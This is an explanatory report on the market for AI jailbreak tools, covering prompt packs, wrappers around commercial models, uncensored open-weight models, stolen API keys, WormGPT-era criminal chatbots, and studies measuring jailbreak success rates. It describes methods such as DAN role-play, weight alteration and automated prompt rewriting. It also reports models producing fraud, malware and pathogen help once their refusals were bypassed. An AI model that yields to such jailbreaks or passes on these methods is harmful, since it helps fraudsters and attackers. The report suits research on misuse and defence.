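# The trade in jailbreak tools for AI chatbots and its effect on misuse

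## What jailbreak tools are and how they are sold

A jailbreak tool is any product, free or paid, that helps people get answers an AI chatbot would normally refuse to give. Some supply jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Others give access to a model with its refusals already removed. Internet users were swapping jailbreaks within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and sellers followed in 2023. The products now range from free prompts to chat services that cost several hundred dollars a month.

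### Safeguards, and what a jailbreak does to them

The companies that run AI models and sell or give access to them (the providers), such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, use several safeguards. They first train the model to refuse certain requests. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) explains that large numbers of workers teach it which requests to refuse and how. Providers also add filters, which are separate programs that check the user's messages and the model's answers, and they monitor accounts and close those that break their rules. These safeguards miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones, and sellers can use the needless refusals as a respectable sales pitch.

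A jailbreak changes the text a model reads without changing the model. Before the user's message, the model has usually received a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions on how to behave. Its answer, including whether it refuses, depends on all of this text together. A jailbreak surrounds a forbidden request with other material to keep the model from refusing as it was trained to. Other customers still get the ordinary model, and the provider can still detect the conversation and ban the user.

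Researchers score a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests that a model answers when the jailbreak is in use. A high rate doesn't guarantee good answers, because a jailbreak doesn't make a weak model more capable. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* points out that a model's capability limits the help it can give, and that safeguards only affect how much of that help it shares.

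Users can go further with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. They can alter the weights, the numbers that determine how the model processes text, until it rarely refuses anything. The resulting "uncensored" model needs no jailbreak, and no provider monitors its use. In May 2026 Hugging Face, a large site for sharing model files, listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public. These figures count uploads, and the number of people who run the models is unknown. The alteration used to require an expert, but free software now does it in minutes on a cheap laptop.

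### Five kinds of product

In *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), the security company Rapid7 describes a market selling a mix of prompt packs, chat services, Telegram bots, altered models and stolen accounts. These products fall into five kinds according to what the buyer gets. Several depend on an API key, a secret code that lets software use a provider's model, with the usage billed to the key's owner.

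| Kind | What the buyer receives | Who pays for the computing | What ends its life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prompts | Text to paste into an ordinary chatbot | The provider, or the user through a normal subscription | The provider retrains the model or adds a filter |
| Rewriters and generators | Software that finds, fills in or composes a jailbreak | As for shared prompts; the seller or user also covers the software's own running costs | The seller stops updating it |
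| Wrappers | A chat window or bot that forwards messages to a provider's model with a hidden jailbreak added | The seller, or the owner of a stolen API key | The provider cancels the key or closes the account |
| Uncensored models sold as a service | A chat window or API key for an altered open-weight model | The seller, who owns or rents the hardware | The server goes down or the customers leave; the model files survive |
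| Stolen or resold accounts | A login or API key for a genuine service | Usually the rightful owner | The owner or provider notices |

Most shared prompts are free, but some people pay for them. Group-IB, another security company, reports in *Weaponized AI* (2026) that the going rate for a step-by-step guide is a one-time payment of about $30. Sellers claim that these guides work on any mainstream chatbot. That is hard to guarantee without updates, because providers keep disabling the jailbreaks they learn about.

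Rewriters and generators try to solve the problem of jailbreak prompts that stop working. The simplest ones only fetch existing prompts. ExtScope, an independent catalogue of browser extensions, reproduces the sales pitch for one that delivers current ChatGPT jailbreaks. The developer argues that searching forums takes time and that the prompts found there may no longer work, and offers to do "all the legwork". The developer also promises no more advertising in the latest version, which hints that they had hoped to earn money from ads. The extension had 15 reviews in Google's extension store, so it is not a mass-market product. With a full rewriter, the user types a plain request and the software, often a language model itself, returns a disguised version to paste into the chatbot.

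Criminal sellers also offer reusable jailbreak templates for several companies' models. Group-IB found one such "framework" on a Russian-language forum. Vincenzo Ciancaglini and David Sancho of the security company Trend Micro more or less predicted these services in 2023 in *Hype vs. Reality*, where they imagined one criminal group maintaining a menu of tested prompts for others. The templates save customers the work of writing and testing their own prompts, but requests still go to the provider's model, usually through the customer's own account, and are subject to the provider's monitoring.

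A wrapper's customer never sees the jailbreak and needs no account with the provider. Many wrappers use a well-known name, most often that of WormGPT, a criminal chatbot launched in 2023, and Rapid7 regards most of the "GPT" brands as disposable. A wrapper's weak point is its connection to the provider, which stops working if the provider cancels the API key. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, which covers the market at the close of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho describe cancelling API keys as a kill switch for malware that queries a chatbot while it runs. A wrapper's seller can restore service with a new key, though the interruption may anger some customers.

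Researchers disagree about how many sellers run their own uncensored models. Ciancaglini and Sancho found no home-grown model on criminal infrastructure and concluded that the underground relies on commercial models. Group-IB counts at least three vendors that charge $30 to $200 a month for self-hosted chatbots, and estimates that they have more than 1,000 customers in total. Its analysts tested one chatbot and confirmed that it lacked restrictions, but a good wrapper around a commercial model would pass the same test, and only the sellers described what ran behind the chatbot. Part of the disagreement is also about definitions, since an altered copy of someone else's open-weight model can be self-hosted without being home-grown.

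The clearest example is Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto that legally sells access to an altered version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It advertises to security testers and developers who are tired of refusals, but it keeps a few limits. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the models will not write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm (*While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*). In October 2026 the firm added a cheaper model based on one from DeepSeek. *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* (Wright, 2026) reports that TechCrunch had found the firm's AI would write code for stealing saved passwords and help cultivate a dangerous pathogen.

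Anyone with some skill can build their own chatbot instead of paying for a subscription. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models, examined 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found experienced members teaching others to build local chatbots from free files, as a substitute for the paid criminal services. One member had posted a script for a complete do-it-yourself version.

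Stolen accounts are the weakest fit for the definition of a jailbreak tool, because a stolen ChatGPT login still has ChatGPT's safeguards. But the account is in someone else's name and someone else pays the bill, so the buyer has much less reason to worry about a ban. The same stolen access can also power a wrapper. It is among the cheapest products in the trade, with prices from 10 cents according to Cynthia Kaiser of Halcyon, a company that sells protection against ransomware (Muncaster, 2026, in *Infosecurity Europe*). In Halcyon's survey of underground markets, jailbroken and stolen AI services together made up most of what was on offer. Resellers also broker API keys for several providers at once, and Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes two newcomers whose offers of this sort quickly drew interest and endorsements on the forums.

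### Sales channels and prices

Very little of this trade requires the dark web. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* finds that criminal AI offers are concentrated on messaging platforms such as Telegram, followed by Reddit, the code-sharing site GitHub and the text-sharing site Pastebin. Hacking forums serve more as a place to advertise, where sellers can build a reputation and answer questions before moving buyers to a private chat. Some services run as bots inside Telegram or Discord, so customers can use them without leaving the app.

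A Telegram bot can also take orders, deliver the goods and handle complaints, so one person can run a shop alone. Sellers use several channels at once for protection. Kaiser told Muncaster that if Telegram bans the channel, the forum thread is still there, and if police seize the forum, the website is still up. The extra channels protect only the means of selling, so the seller of a wrapper still has nothing to sell if its API key is cancelled.

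Sellers price these tools like ordinary software, with a free tier or trial and then monthly plans that add faster answers, private support or API access. Some charge by the message instead. Most subscriptions start at a few dozen dollars. Rapid7 has seen professional systems advertised for thousands, though it warns that prices fluctuate with takedowns, fraud and rebranding. Revenue can also be modest. According to the summary of an academic study in *AI’s Criminal Underground Revealed*, one service took in a little over $28,000 in two months, and such services generally charged far less than ordinary malware vendors.

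Underground sellers commonly ask for cryptocurrency, which avoids card companies that might question the sale or reverse the payment. This also means that a cheated buyer gets no refund. Payment can still look like an ordinary online purchase. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) describes Kriminal, a chatbot marketed to criminals on the open web, which has a public page with five price tiers and a crypto checkout styled like that of the payment company Stripe.

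### Who the users are

There is no full count of who uses jailbreak tools, because sellers do not publish customer lists and an uncensored model running on a home computer sends no usage data to anyone. The limited evidence available suggests that the customers are a mixed group.

Some people are curious to see a famous chatbot misbehave, while others want sexual or violent fiction that mainstream models won't write. Michigan Public reports that several X users told their followers they generate pornography with altered models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* lists erotic role-play among the advertised uses, along with malicious code and hacking. Much of this is legal, but the most serious exception is sexual material about children.

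Security testers have a practical reason to want fewer refusals, because checking a system's defences involves the same questions as breaking them. Police may want a model that will simulate a terrorist's planning. A seller who advertises to defenders cannot easily tell them from attackers, and an underground seller has no reason to try. The label "uncensored" offers little help, since Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* uses it to mean only that the usual restrictions are missing.

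Among criminals, novices are the natural customers for a ready-made chatbot, but they are also the most likely to be disappointed. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime communities, found many complaints from beginners and concluded that producing anything useful with AI tools still takes substantial expertise. Experienced criminals can get more out of a model but have less need for a packaged product because they can run an open-weight model themselves or hire help. Since January 2026, Sophos has seen more forum posts seeking specialists who can use AI on someone else's behalf.

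### From a sale to added harmful use

Sales figures for jailbreak tools are not a reliable measure of danger. Many buyers lose interest or find that they have paid for nothing, and many who do use the tools want to write fiction or test security. Even when a buyer does cause harm, the tool may not have made a difference, because the same person might have done the same thing with a free prompt.

The important measure is added harmful use, which is the harmful use a tool causes beyond what the same people would have done with free alternatives. It can differ greatly from the sales figure, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 people subscribe to a wrapper. Of these, 400 give up within a day, 500 write explicit stories, test their own systems or play around, and 100 use it for phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). If each of those 100 runs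 three campaigns, the total is 300 harmful campaigns.

If the wrapper is removed but the free jailbreaks remain, 90 of the 100 people switch to those and, because the free route is slower, run two campaigns each. The other ten give up. That makes 180 campaigns, so the wrapper adds 300 − 180 = 120. Of these, 30 come from the ten people who would otherwise have dropped out. The other 90 come from people who would have run campaigns anyway but work faster with the wrapper, so a count of new criminals would miss those 90 campaigns.

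If the free jailbreaks were just as quick, the ninety would have run 270 campaigns without the wrapper, and the added harmful use would fall to 30 campaigns. Sales would still be 1,000 and observed campaigns still 300. Added harmful use can even be negative if buyers waste time on a worthless product when they would otherwise have used a free tool that works.

No one can observe what would have happened without the tool, so the evidence is indirect. Researchers can buy a subscription and test the product, which shows whether it works but not what other customers do with it. They can also inspect its code, as the company ThreatDown did with Kriminal, and learn whose model produces the answers. If the public can already use that model, the seller has added a jailbreak and some convenience, and the tool's effect depends on how much those help its users.

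Forum discussions give more direct evidence about buyers. They include complaints, boasts and recommendations of free substitutes, but the people posting may be lying, and users who don't post leave no trace. Counts of posts are even less reliable. Halcyon found 38 posts mentioning AI-powered crime tools in December and 1,486 in February, an increase that could come from new demand or from a few sellers with automated posting. Figures from the same company can also conflict. In Group-IB's white paper, 251 is the number of jailbreak posts about OpenAI's models since January 2021, possibly including duplicates, and the total for the first nine months of 2025 is roughly equal to the total for 2024. A later Group-IB article gives 251 as the number of all jailbreak listings up to the same point in 2025, and describes it as almost twice the 2024 total.

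Court records can identify customers, payments and victims, as in Microsoft's lawsuit over Storm-2139, a network that sold stolen model access, but they exist only where somebody was caught or sued. Providers have the most direct view because they can examine what an account asked for and what the model answered. Google, for example, has reported on underground services that claim to be independent models but rely on jailbroken commercial ones, and says it disables accounts tied to malicious activity. But a provider sees only its own models and chooses which cases to publish. It also cannot see what a banned customer does next, which it would need to know to estimate how much harmful use the tools add.

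## Free jailbreak prompts on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing sites

Every paid jailbreak tool competes with free prompts. By late 2025, one Reddit forum devoted to free jailbreaks had more than 200,000 members. The amount of harmful use a paid tool adds depends largely on how well the free prompts work and how easily newcomers can find them.

### From a Reddit post to prompt libraries

The best-known early jailbreak came from r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum about the chatbot. In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, a member found that it would ignore some of its rules while playing a character called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". According to Garbage Day's *Redditors Created A System For Threatening ChatGPT*, other members took up the idea, and the forum more or less became a group project to make ChatGPT do things it shouldn't. Some of their aims were fairly innocent, such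 as using it in place of a therapist.

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on three Reddit forums, six Discord servers (group chats), three websites and two public datasets. They counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, going mostly by users' own labels. Their earliest copy of DAN dates from January 2023, a month after the original post, so the collection misses some prompts from the first weeks.

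Of the three websites, only JailbreakChat was devoted to jailbreaks. It held just 79, which visitors voted on according to whether they worked, and it stopped updating after May 2023. AIPRM, a browser extension that puts ready-made prompts into ChatGPT, had about a million users, but only 25 of its 3,930 prompts were jailbreaks. FlowGPT, a general prompt-sharing site, had 405 jailbreaks, the most of any source in the study, but they made up less than 5% of its prompts.

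Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 (79%) did so only once. Another 28 accounts remained active for more than 100 days and shared about nine jailbreaks each. The most active account posted 36 on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly moved from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to newer models such as GPT-4. This small group did the same kind of maintenance as paid services, but for free.

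Copying a jailbreak also saved people from writing a long prompt. The average jailbreak was 555 tokens, or roughly 400 words, about 50% longer than an ordinary shared prompt. Shen and colleagues compared the wording of the jailbreaks and sorted them into 131 families of near-copies. More than 90% of the families had fewer than nine members, and these small families lasted 42 days on average. The 11 larger families lasted 208 days and appeared on seven of the 14 sources on average. The researchers suspect that people copied the jailbreaks that worked, which is plausible because commenters often discussed whether a new jailbreak worked.

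A family of jailbreak prompts usually started on Reddit or Discord and reached prompt-sharing sites an average of 23 days later. Some took much longer because Discord members asked each other not to repost the prompts in public, where providers might notice them. One family that started on Discord took 109 days to reach the sites and 142 to reach Reddit.

Reddit and Discord supplied most of the jailbreaks in the collection until September 2023, when websites began to supply more than 75%. Shen and colleagues describe this as a move from forums to prompt-sharing websites, but their data from JailbreakChat end in May and those from AIPRM in June. FlowGPT was therefore the only website they were still tracking that autumn, and the shift may reflect its growth more than a general change in users' habits.

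Users on FlowGPT began to package jailbreaks with a model, so visitors could start chatting without copying a prompt, as they had to with a forum post. This was already close to a paid wrapper, but free. Forums became places to advertise these packages. FlowGPT and a similar site, Poe, also came to host openly malicious chatbots.

### How well the prompts worked in 2023

Shen and colleagues tested 55 jailbreaks, five from each of the 11 larger families. They had GPT-4 write 30 questions on each of 13 subjects that OpenAI's rules restricted, and asked every question five times with every jailbreak, for a total of 107,250 attempts. An attempt succeeded only if the model answered the question, so general background on a restricted subject did not count.

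The results for GPT-3.5, in the version of March 2023, show how much the jailbreaks added to plain asking:

| Subject of the questions | Success with no jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.7% | 63.2% | 100% |
| Illegal activity | 5.3% | 51.7% | 100% |
| Malware | 8.7% | 64.0% | 100% |
| Political lobbying | 96.7% | 89.6% | 100% |
| All 13 subjects | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |

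The overall average of 68.5% somewhat overstates the effect of the jailbreaks, because GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without one. For example, OpenAI's rules restricted political lobbying and legal advice, but the model usually helped with both when asked directly. On lobbying, the average jailbreak made the model less likely to answer, because some of the role-play led it to refuse. The jailbreaks made the biggest difference on subjects like fraud, where the model otherwise refused almost every time.

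Popularity was only a rough guide to how well a jailbreak worked. The researchers also tried 129 jailbreaks from the smaller families, which had an average success rate of 64.4%, just below that of the famous ones. Sixteen of them worked more than 95% of the time. A user who picked a free jailbreak roughly at random in the spring of 2023 had a decent chance of getting a good one. A paid product could hardly improve on the success rate of the best free jailbreaks, though a seller could still compete on convenience or privacy.

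The free prompts became much less effective when OpenAI released a new version of GPT-3.5 on 6 November 2023. The same 55 jailbreaks had an average success rate of 67.1% on the June version but 10.3% on the new one, where the best had a rate of only 47.7%. Questions asked without a jailbreak succeeded about as often as before, so most of the old jailbreaks now lowered the chance of success. The new version even refused to do a simple sum when the request included one of the jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had probably added an undisclosed safeguard against the jailbreaks themselves.

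After the fix, three jailbreaks from the smaller families, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT, still worked more than 80% of the time. But a newcomer could not easily tell which three, and most of the jailbreaks the forums had collected over the year no longer worked on the latest model. That created an opportunity for paid products. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes an uncensored AI service sold by subscription as an alternative to jailbreaks for ChatGPT and Claude.

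### Writing a jailbreak without help

Fewer people would need a seller or a forum if they could write their own jailbreaks. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 92 ChatGPT users to jailbreak GPT-3.5 so that it would help create a believable fake news story. The researchers classed the half who rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or less out of 10 as novices, and the rest as experts. Participants learned what a jailbreak is but saw no examples. They could try as often as they liked and stop whenever they wanted, and each received a $15 gift card.

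Human raters scored every answer from 0 (a refusal) to 3 (a detailed response), and each participant's result was their best score. The experts were more likely to reach 2 or 3, while some novices never got beyond 0. Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking outright for the fake story, which never worked. Nearly half of them then made small changes to the request, which didn't work either.

The experts had an advantage because they knew the jailbreaks already in circulation, and 41 of the 46 imitated them. The novices' attempts were more varied. Some novices came up with an approach not found among the 448 jailbreaks the researchers had gathered online, and everyone who used it got at least one detailed answer.

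Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write the jailbreak. This made no statistically significant difference, although with 46 people in each condition the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Automated revision was more effective. The researchers had a language model do much the same work that paid rewriters sell, revising 766 of the participants' failed attempts up to 100 times each, and 729 eventually worked.

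Many people in 2023 therefore didn't need to buy anything to get a chatbot to write fake news. But when Yu and colleagues tested the jailbreaks they had found online, requests for misinformation succeeded more often than any other kind, so a novice who got the fake story might well have failed to get malware. The study also didn't give participants jailbreaks written by other people, which a real novice would probably look for first. The participants who scored 0 could have tried a free one before paying for a subscription.

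Evidence from ordinary use also suggests that jailbreaking did not require rare skill. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) compared real conversations with chatbots and found that jailbreak attempts, successful or not, were hardly more complex than normal chats. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation, the average gap was 0.016. Even conversations from specialist jailbreaking communities differed only slightly from those of the general public. These measures describe the text, so they would miss a clever idea expressed in simple words. Over time, the chatbots' replies became less toxic while users' messages stayed about as complex, which the paper interprets as a sign of better safeguards.

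### Lower success rates in 2025

In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) tested more recent prompts on newer models. They collected 198 unique prompts from Discord, Reddit, GitHub and security forums between January and May 2025. They rewrote each prompt in 71 ways and tried every version on nine models, five from Anthropic and four from OpenAI. Only 2.0% of the attempts produced harmful content. The rate ranged from 0.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet.

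It is tempting to put this 2.0% next to the 68.5% from 2023 and conclude that free jailbreaks had nearly died out. But the studies measured different things, and Yu and colleagues' test of the jailbreaks they found online gives a third figure:

| | Shen and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Gasmi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 55 from the most widely copied families | 448 from forums and websites | 198 from early 2025, each in 71 versions |
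| Models | GPT-3.5 (five others tested separately) | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 | Nine from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Requests | 390 questions, including legal and financial advice | Drawn from 161 requests for harmful or explicit material | The collected prompts themselves, with no shared list of questions |
| What counts as success | A real answer | Anything except a refusal | Harmful content; partial or ambiguous answers don't count |
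| Average success rate | 68.5% | 20% to 29%, depending on the type of jailbreak | 2.0% |

Yu and colleagues found success rates less than half as high as Shen and colleagues did, despite defining success more broadly. Better safeguards can't explain much of the gap, because both studies used jailbreaks and models from the same period. The choice of questions probably explains some of it, since Yu and colleagues left out requests for legal and financial advice, which chatbots readily gave. The choice of jailbreaks may also matter, because Shen and colleagues' main test used only the most copied families.

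The scoring rule makes an even bigger difference. In the 2025 study, 52.9% of the attempts ended in a clear refusal and 44.9% in something between refusal and compliance. Yu and colleagues counted anything except a refusal as a success, and under that rule the 2.0% could rise to almost 47%. Many of the extra successes would be useless to a criminal, which is a good reason not to count them. In Yu and colleagues' test, the best of five answers to a request averaged less than 1 on the scale from 0 to 3, where 1 meant a reply with no real information.

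Averaging over 71 versions also lowers the 2025 figure. If a jailbreak works in three versions and fails in the other 68, its success rate is about 4%, but a user needs only one version that works. The average describes someone who picks versions at random, which forum members don't do because they can read in the comments what worked for others.

The study probably also tested duplicate prompts, which would give extra weight to prompts that people had reposted. Testing 198 prompts in 71 versions on nine models takes 126,522 attempts, but Gasmi and colleagues report 199,368 and attribute the extra ones to retries after technical failures. However, 199,368 is exactly 312 × 71 × 9, and 312 is the number of prompts they had before removing duplicates.

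Elsewhere the paper reports success rates of 11% and 17% for prompts that its scoring system rated as low and moderate risk. These are hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 2.0%. They are based on 22,152 tests, exactly one ninth of the total, so the most likely explanation is that they count a version as successful if it got past at least one of the nine models, though the paper doesn't say so. If that is right, a person willing to try all nine models would have got through with about one version in seven.

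Comparisons within a single study are safer. Shen and colleagues kept the jailbreaks and the questions the same while OpenAI changed the model, so the fall from 67% to 10% is good evidence that old jailbreaks stop working, but weak evidence of how well new ones would have worked on the November model. Gasmi and colleagues found that OpenAI's models had become more resistant, from 1.9% for GPT-4o to 0.6% for GPT-4.5, while Anthropic's had become less resistant, from 0.9% for Claude Haiku to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Few of the rewriting methods worked well against both companies' models. A free jailbreak in 2025 was therefore less widely effective than the best ones of 2023, and finding one that worked took more trial and error.

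### Closures and moves to private channels

Jailbreak prompts have become harder to find on Reddit since Shen and colleagues did their research. r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum on the subject, had about 13,500 members then. It had over 229,000 when Reddit banned it on 18 December 2025, apparently without warning, as PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that day.

Reddit's reasons for closing the forum are not entirely clear. The notice cited a rule against interfering with the normal running of the site. But WIRED's *Google's and OpenAI's Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* describes a more obvious problem with the forum, where a member had posted a photo of a woman in a sari and asked for a version in a bikini, and someone had replied with a deepfake. Reddit deleted both posts after WIRED pointed them out, and a spokesperson said the site prohibits intimate images made without consent.

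The forum contributed less to this kind of abuse than it might seem. The Star (2025) reports that in a few tests WIRED ran itself, basic requests in plain English were enough to turn photos of clothed women into bikini deepfakes. People who didn't know that, or didn't want to do it themselves, could ask someone on the forum. Closing the forum removed that help but didn't change the image generators.

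Other platforms were tightening their rules at about the same time. X announced terms, effective 15 January 2026, that forbid jailbreaking and allow the company to close the accounts of people who do it. PiunikaWeb also mentions that GitHub was removing jailbreak collections and that displaced Reddit users were filling up Discord servers.

Some tried to rebuild the forum elsewhere. Two days after the ban, someone registered a web address for a successor, which runs on software that anyone can host, so Reddit cannot close it. The successor attracts few visitors, and URLert, a service that checks websites, lists it at about number 1.8 million in a popularity ranking. FlowGPT was at about number 12,000 in January 2026, when URLert described it as a hub for prompts on coding, academic writing and role-play. That ranking covers the whole site, and jailbreaks were a small part of the site even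 in 2023.

The larger communities are now on Discord. In May 2026 Discord's directory listed a server for jailbreaking and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) with 53,359 members, and another with 13,863. FlowGPT's server had 33,722. These numbers can't simply be added up and compared with Reddit's 229,000, because people join several servers and many never come back. About 6,000 members of the biggest jailbreaking server were online when Discord took its count. The directory lists only servers whose owners want strangers to find them. Other groups meet on Telegram. *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, points to a 404 Media report about one that jailbreaks xAI's chatbot.

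The move to chat groups could help the paid trade. A web search can find a Reddit post, but only members of a Discord server can see its messages. A novice who would once have copied a prompt from Reddit may now come across an advertisement first. No published figures show whether sales rose after the ban.

The free supply may even have improved for people who do get into these groups. Providers can train their detectors on jailbreaks that appear in public, so one that stays inside a closed group is more likely to keep working. In tests that Gasmi and colleagues ran before the ban, prompts from Discord already succeeded slightly more often than those from Reddit (2.8% versus 2.1%).

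## WormGPT and the services that followed it, 2023 to 2025

WormGPT was one of the first criminal chatbots to become widely known. It went on sale in June 2023 and closed six weeks later, when its seller told customers that a jailbroken ChatGPT would work just as well. By then other sellers were offering similar services, and researchers at Indiana University bought as many as they could to find out what customers got for their money.

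### Six weeks of WormGPT

The seller, who went by "Last", announced the project in March 2023 on Hack Forums, an English-language forum with many novice hackers. Outpost24's *Dark AI tools*, a security company's history of the project, dates the first sales to 28 June. A subscription cost €100 a month or €550 a year, and a private installation cost €5,000. Last said that WormGPT ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model that the research group EleutherAI had released in 2021, and that he had trained it further on data about malware. He also told forum members that it didn't use a ChatGPT jailbreak, a method he called unreliable. Sancho and Ciancaglini thought WormGPT was probably the only real custom model on Hack Forums, though they couldn't tell what data it had been trained on.

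WormGPT drew press attention in July. The security company SlashNext asked it for an email that would trick an employee into paying a fake invoice, and called the results "unsettling". PC Gamer's *'ChatGPT's evil twin' WormGPT is devoid of morals* brought the story to a general audience and gave the tool's price as €60 a month. But criminals already had other ways to get a convincing email. Sancho and Ciancaglini report that in April the maker of GoMailPro, a program popular with spammers, had announced a ChatGPT feature for drafting messages.

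The business behind WormGPT was rather chaotic. In mid-July, Last said his developer was thinking of buying the whole project. A day later, a second Telegram channel began selling WormGPT for $90 a month. Last told his followers that anyone selling it outside his two forum threads was a reseller or a scammer. On 21 July, a customer posted the web address that WormGPT's software used to reach the model. The address required no password, so anyone who saw the post could use the service for free.

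Last gave an interview to the security journalist Brian Krebs at the start of August. KrebsOnSecurity (2023) identified him as a 23-year-old programmer in Portugal, who said that about 200 customers had paid so far. He also said that WormGPT now refused to discuss several subjects, including ransomware and financial crime, and that he was working on blocking fake-invoice emails too. He was therefore adding restrictions to a chatbot he had sold as unrestricted. In late July, though, he was still telling a forum member that WormGPT would write malware that most antivirus programs would miss.

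The interview appeared on 8 August, and Last closed the service that day or the next, blaming the media attention. In his closing statement, which Outpost24 reproduces, he called WormGPT "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and wrote that anyone could get the same or better results with a well-known jailbreak, or could use GPT-J themselves. This was plausible, because GPT-J was older and weaker than the model behind ChatGPT, and free jailbreaks for ChatGPT worked well that summer. Last had good reason to play down his product once the press had named him, but he had told Krebs much the same thing before the article came out, when he still had subscriptions to sell. Big Think reports that he never faced criminal charges and that it is unclear how much damage WormGPT's users did, if any.

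### FraudGPT and its siblings

On 22 July, while WormGPT was in the news, a vendor called CanadianKingpin12 began advertising an AI service on a Telegram channel that also dealt in stolen cards and money laundering. Within a week he was offering four services: FraudGPT for $90 a month, DarkBARD for $100, DarkBERT for $110, and DarkGPT for a single payment of $200. He said he was a reseller and had no part in developing them.

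Sancho and Ciancaglini doubted that any of the four was a new model. WormGPT had taken a team several months to build, and they thought it unlikely that someone had paid to develop four different systems at once. They also found no proof that the products worked, only advertising and demonstration videos. They guessed that the services were wrappers around ChatGPT or Google's Bard, run on stolen accounts.

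In the Telegram posts, the vendor claimed that FraudGPT had more than 3,000 successful users. Outpost24 found another of his advertisements, in which he claimed over 3,000 confirmed sales on various criminal marketplaces since 2019. FraudGPT didn't exist in 2019, so that figure must include his other goods, and the 3,000 "users" may well have come from the same total.

The vendor began deleting his posts and videos about all four products on 3 August. According to Outpost24, none of the tools it investigated, including WormGPT, worked for more than a month and a half, although some customers appeared to have bought yearly or lifetime licences.

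### Fourteen services and 198 free chatbots

The Indiana University study, *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), takes its title from an abbreviation for a malicious application built on a large language model. The researchers used 145 search terms to gather 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums, covering November 2022 to October 2023. GPT-4 picked out the likely matches, and the researchers checked them by hand. Only 25 listings, from 11 vendors, were for criminal chatbots. They advertised 14 services, the earliest being CodeGPT in April 2023. Most of these listings appeared in July and August, when WormGPT was getting publicity.

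The researchers obtained working samples of nine services, paying for seven and using free trials for two. They also looked for free equivalents among the ready-made chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT. They found 749 candidates, screened them for suspicious content, and asked those that remained for malicious code, phishing emails and phishing web pages. A chatbot counted as malicious if it gave at least one usable answer in three tries. By that test, 198 were malicious, 125 on Poe and 73 on FlowGPT.

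The 73 free chatbots on FlowGPT had an average of 10,603 uses each, or roughly 774,000 in total, compared with an average of 3,846 for a sample of 100 popular chatbots of other kinds. Most of these uses may have had nothing to do with crime, because a chatbot that no longer refused to write explicit stories could also pass the researchers' test. Still, while WormGPT cost €100 a month, free chatbots that would help with phishing or malware were easy to find and had many visitors.

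### What ran behind the paid services

None of the nine services that Lin and colleagues obtained had its own model. They could read the source code or the page that hosted the chatbot for some services, and for the rest they watched the data passing between their computer and the service. EscapeGPT's messages, for example, contained the name of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and a label for a jailbreak.

To check three uncertain cases, the researchers trained a program to recognise which of six models had written an answer. They used 15,114 sample answers, and when the program named a model, it was right 87% of the time. It matched EscapeGPT to GPT-3.5, DarkGPT to an older OpenAI model called Davinci-003, and FreedomGPT to Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, an altered version of an open-weight Meta model. All three results agreed with the other clues.

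Two of the services, WolfGPT and Evil-GPT, didn't include a jailbreak. They passed the customer's request to Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, models that OpenAI sold to any developer and that rarely refused requests. According to Sancho and Ciancaglini, a forum member who tried Evil-GPT said that it needed an OpenAI API key. If buyers had to supply their own key, Evil-GPT's $10 price got them a small program for using an account they already had. Sancho and Ciancaglini thought that $10 might be a bargain if it included someone else's key, a working jailbreak and a way to hide the user's location, but Lin and colleagues found no jailbreak in the code.

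The researchers extracted part of EscapeGPT's hidden instructions, which resembled a free jailbreak on the website JailbreakChat. They also compared programs written by the paid services with programs that GPT-3.5 wrote under free jailbreaks. One pair was identical except for the comments, which are notes for human readers. For most services, the code was on average slightly more similar to the jailbroken GPT-3.5's code than to the other paid services' code.

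### How good the output was

Lin and colleagues tested the services with 31 requests, each made three times. The requests came from the sellers' own advertisements, so they should have been what the products did best. Code had to compile, meaning that a computer could turn it into a program, and go undetected by VirusTotal, a site that scans files with many antivirus programs. Emails had to get past a spam filter and score 12 or lower for readability on the Gunning Fog Index, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs. Web pages had to work in a browser and go undetected by VirusTotal.

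The last three columns of the table give the share of attempts that passed every check.

| Service | Price | What ran behind it | Code | Emails | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak | 67% | 25% | 100% |
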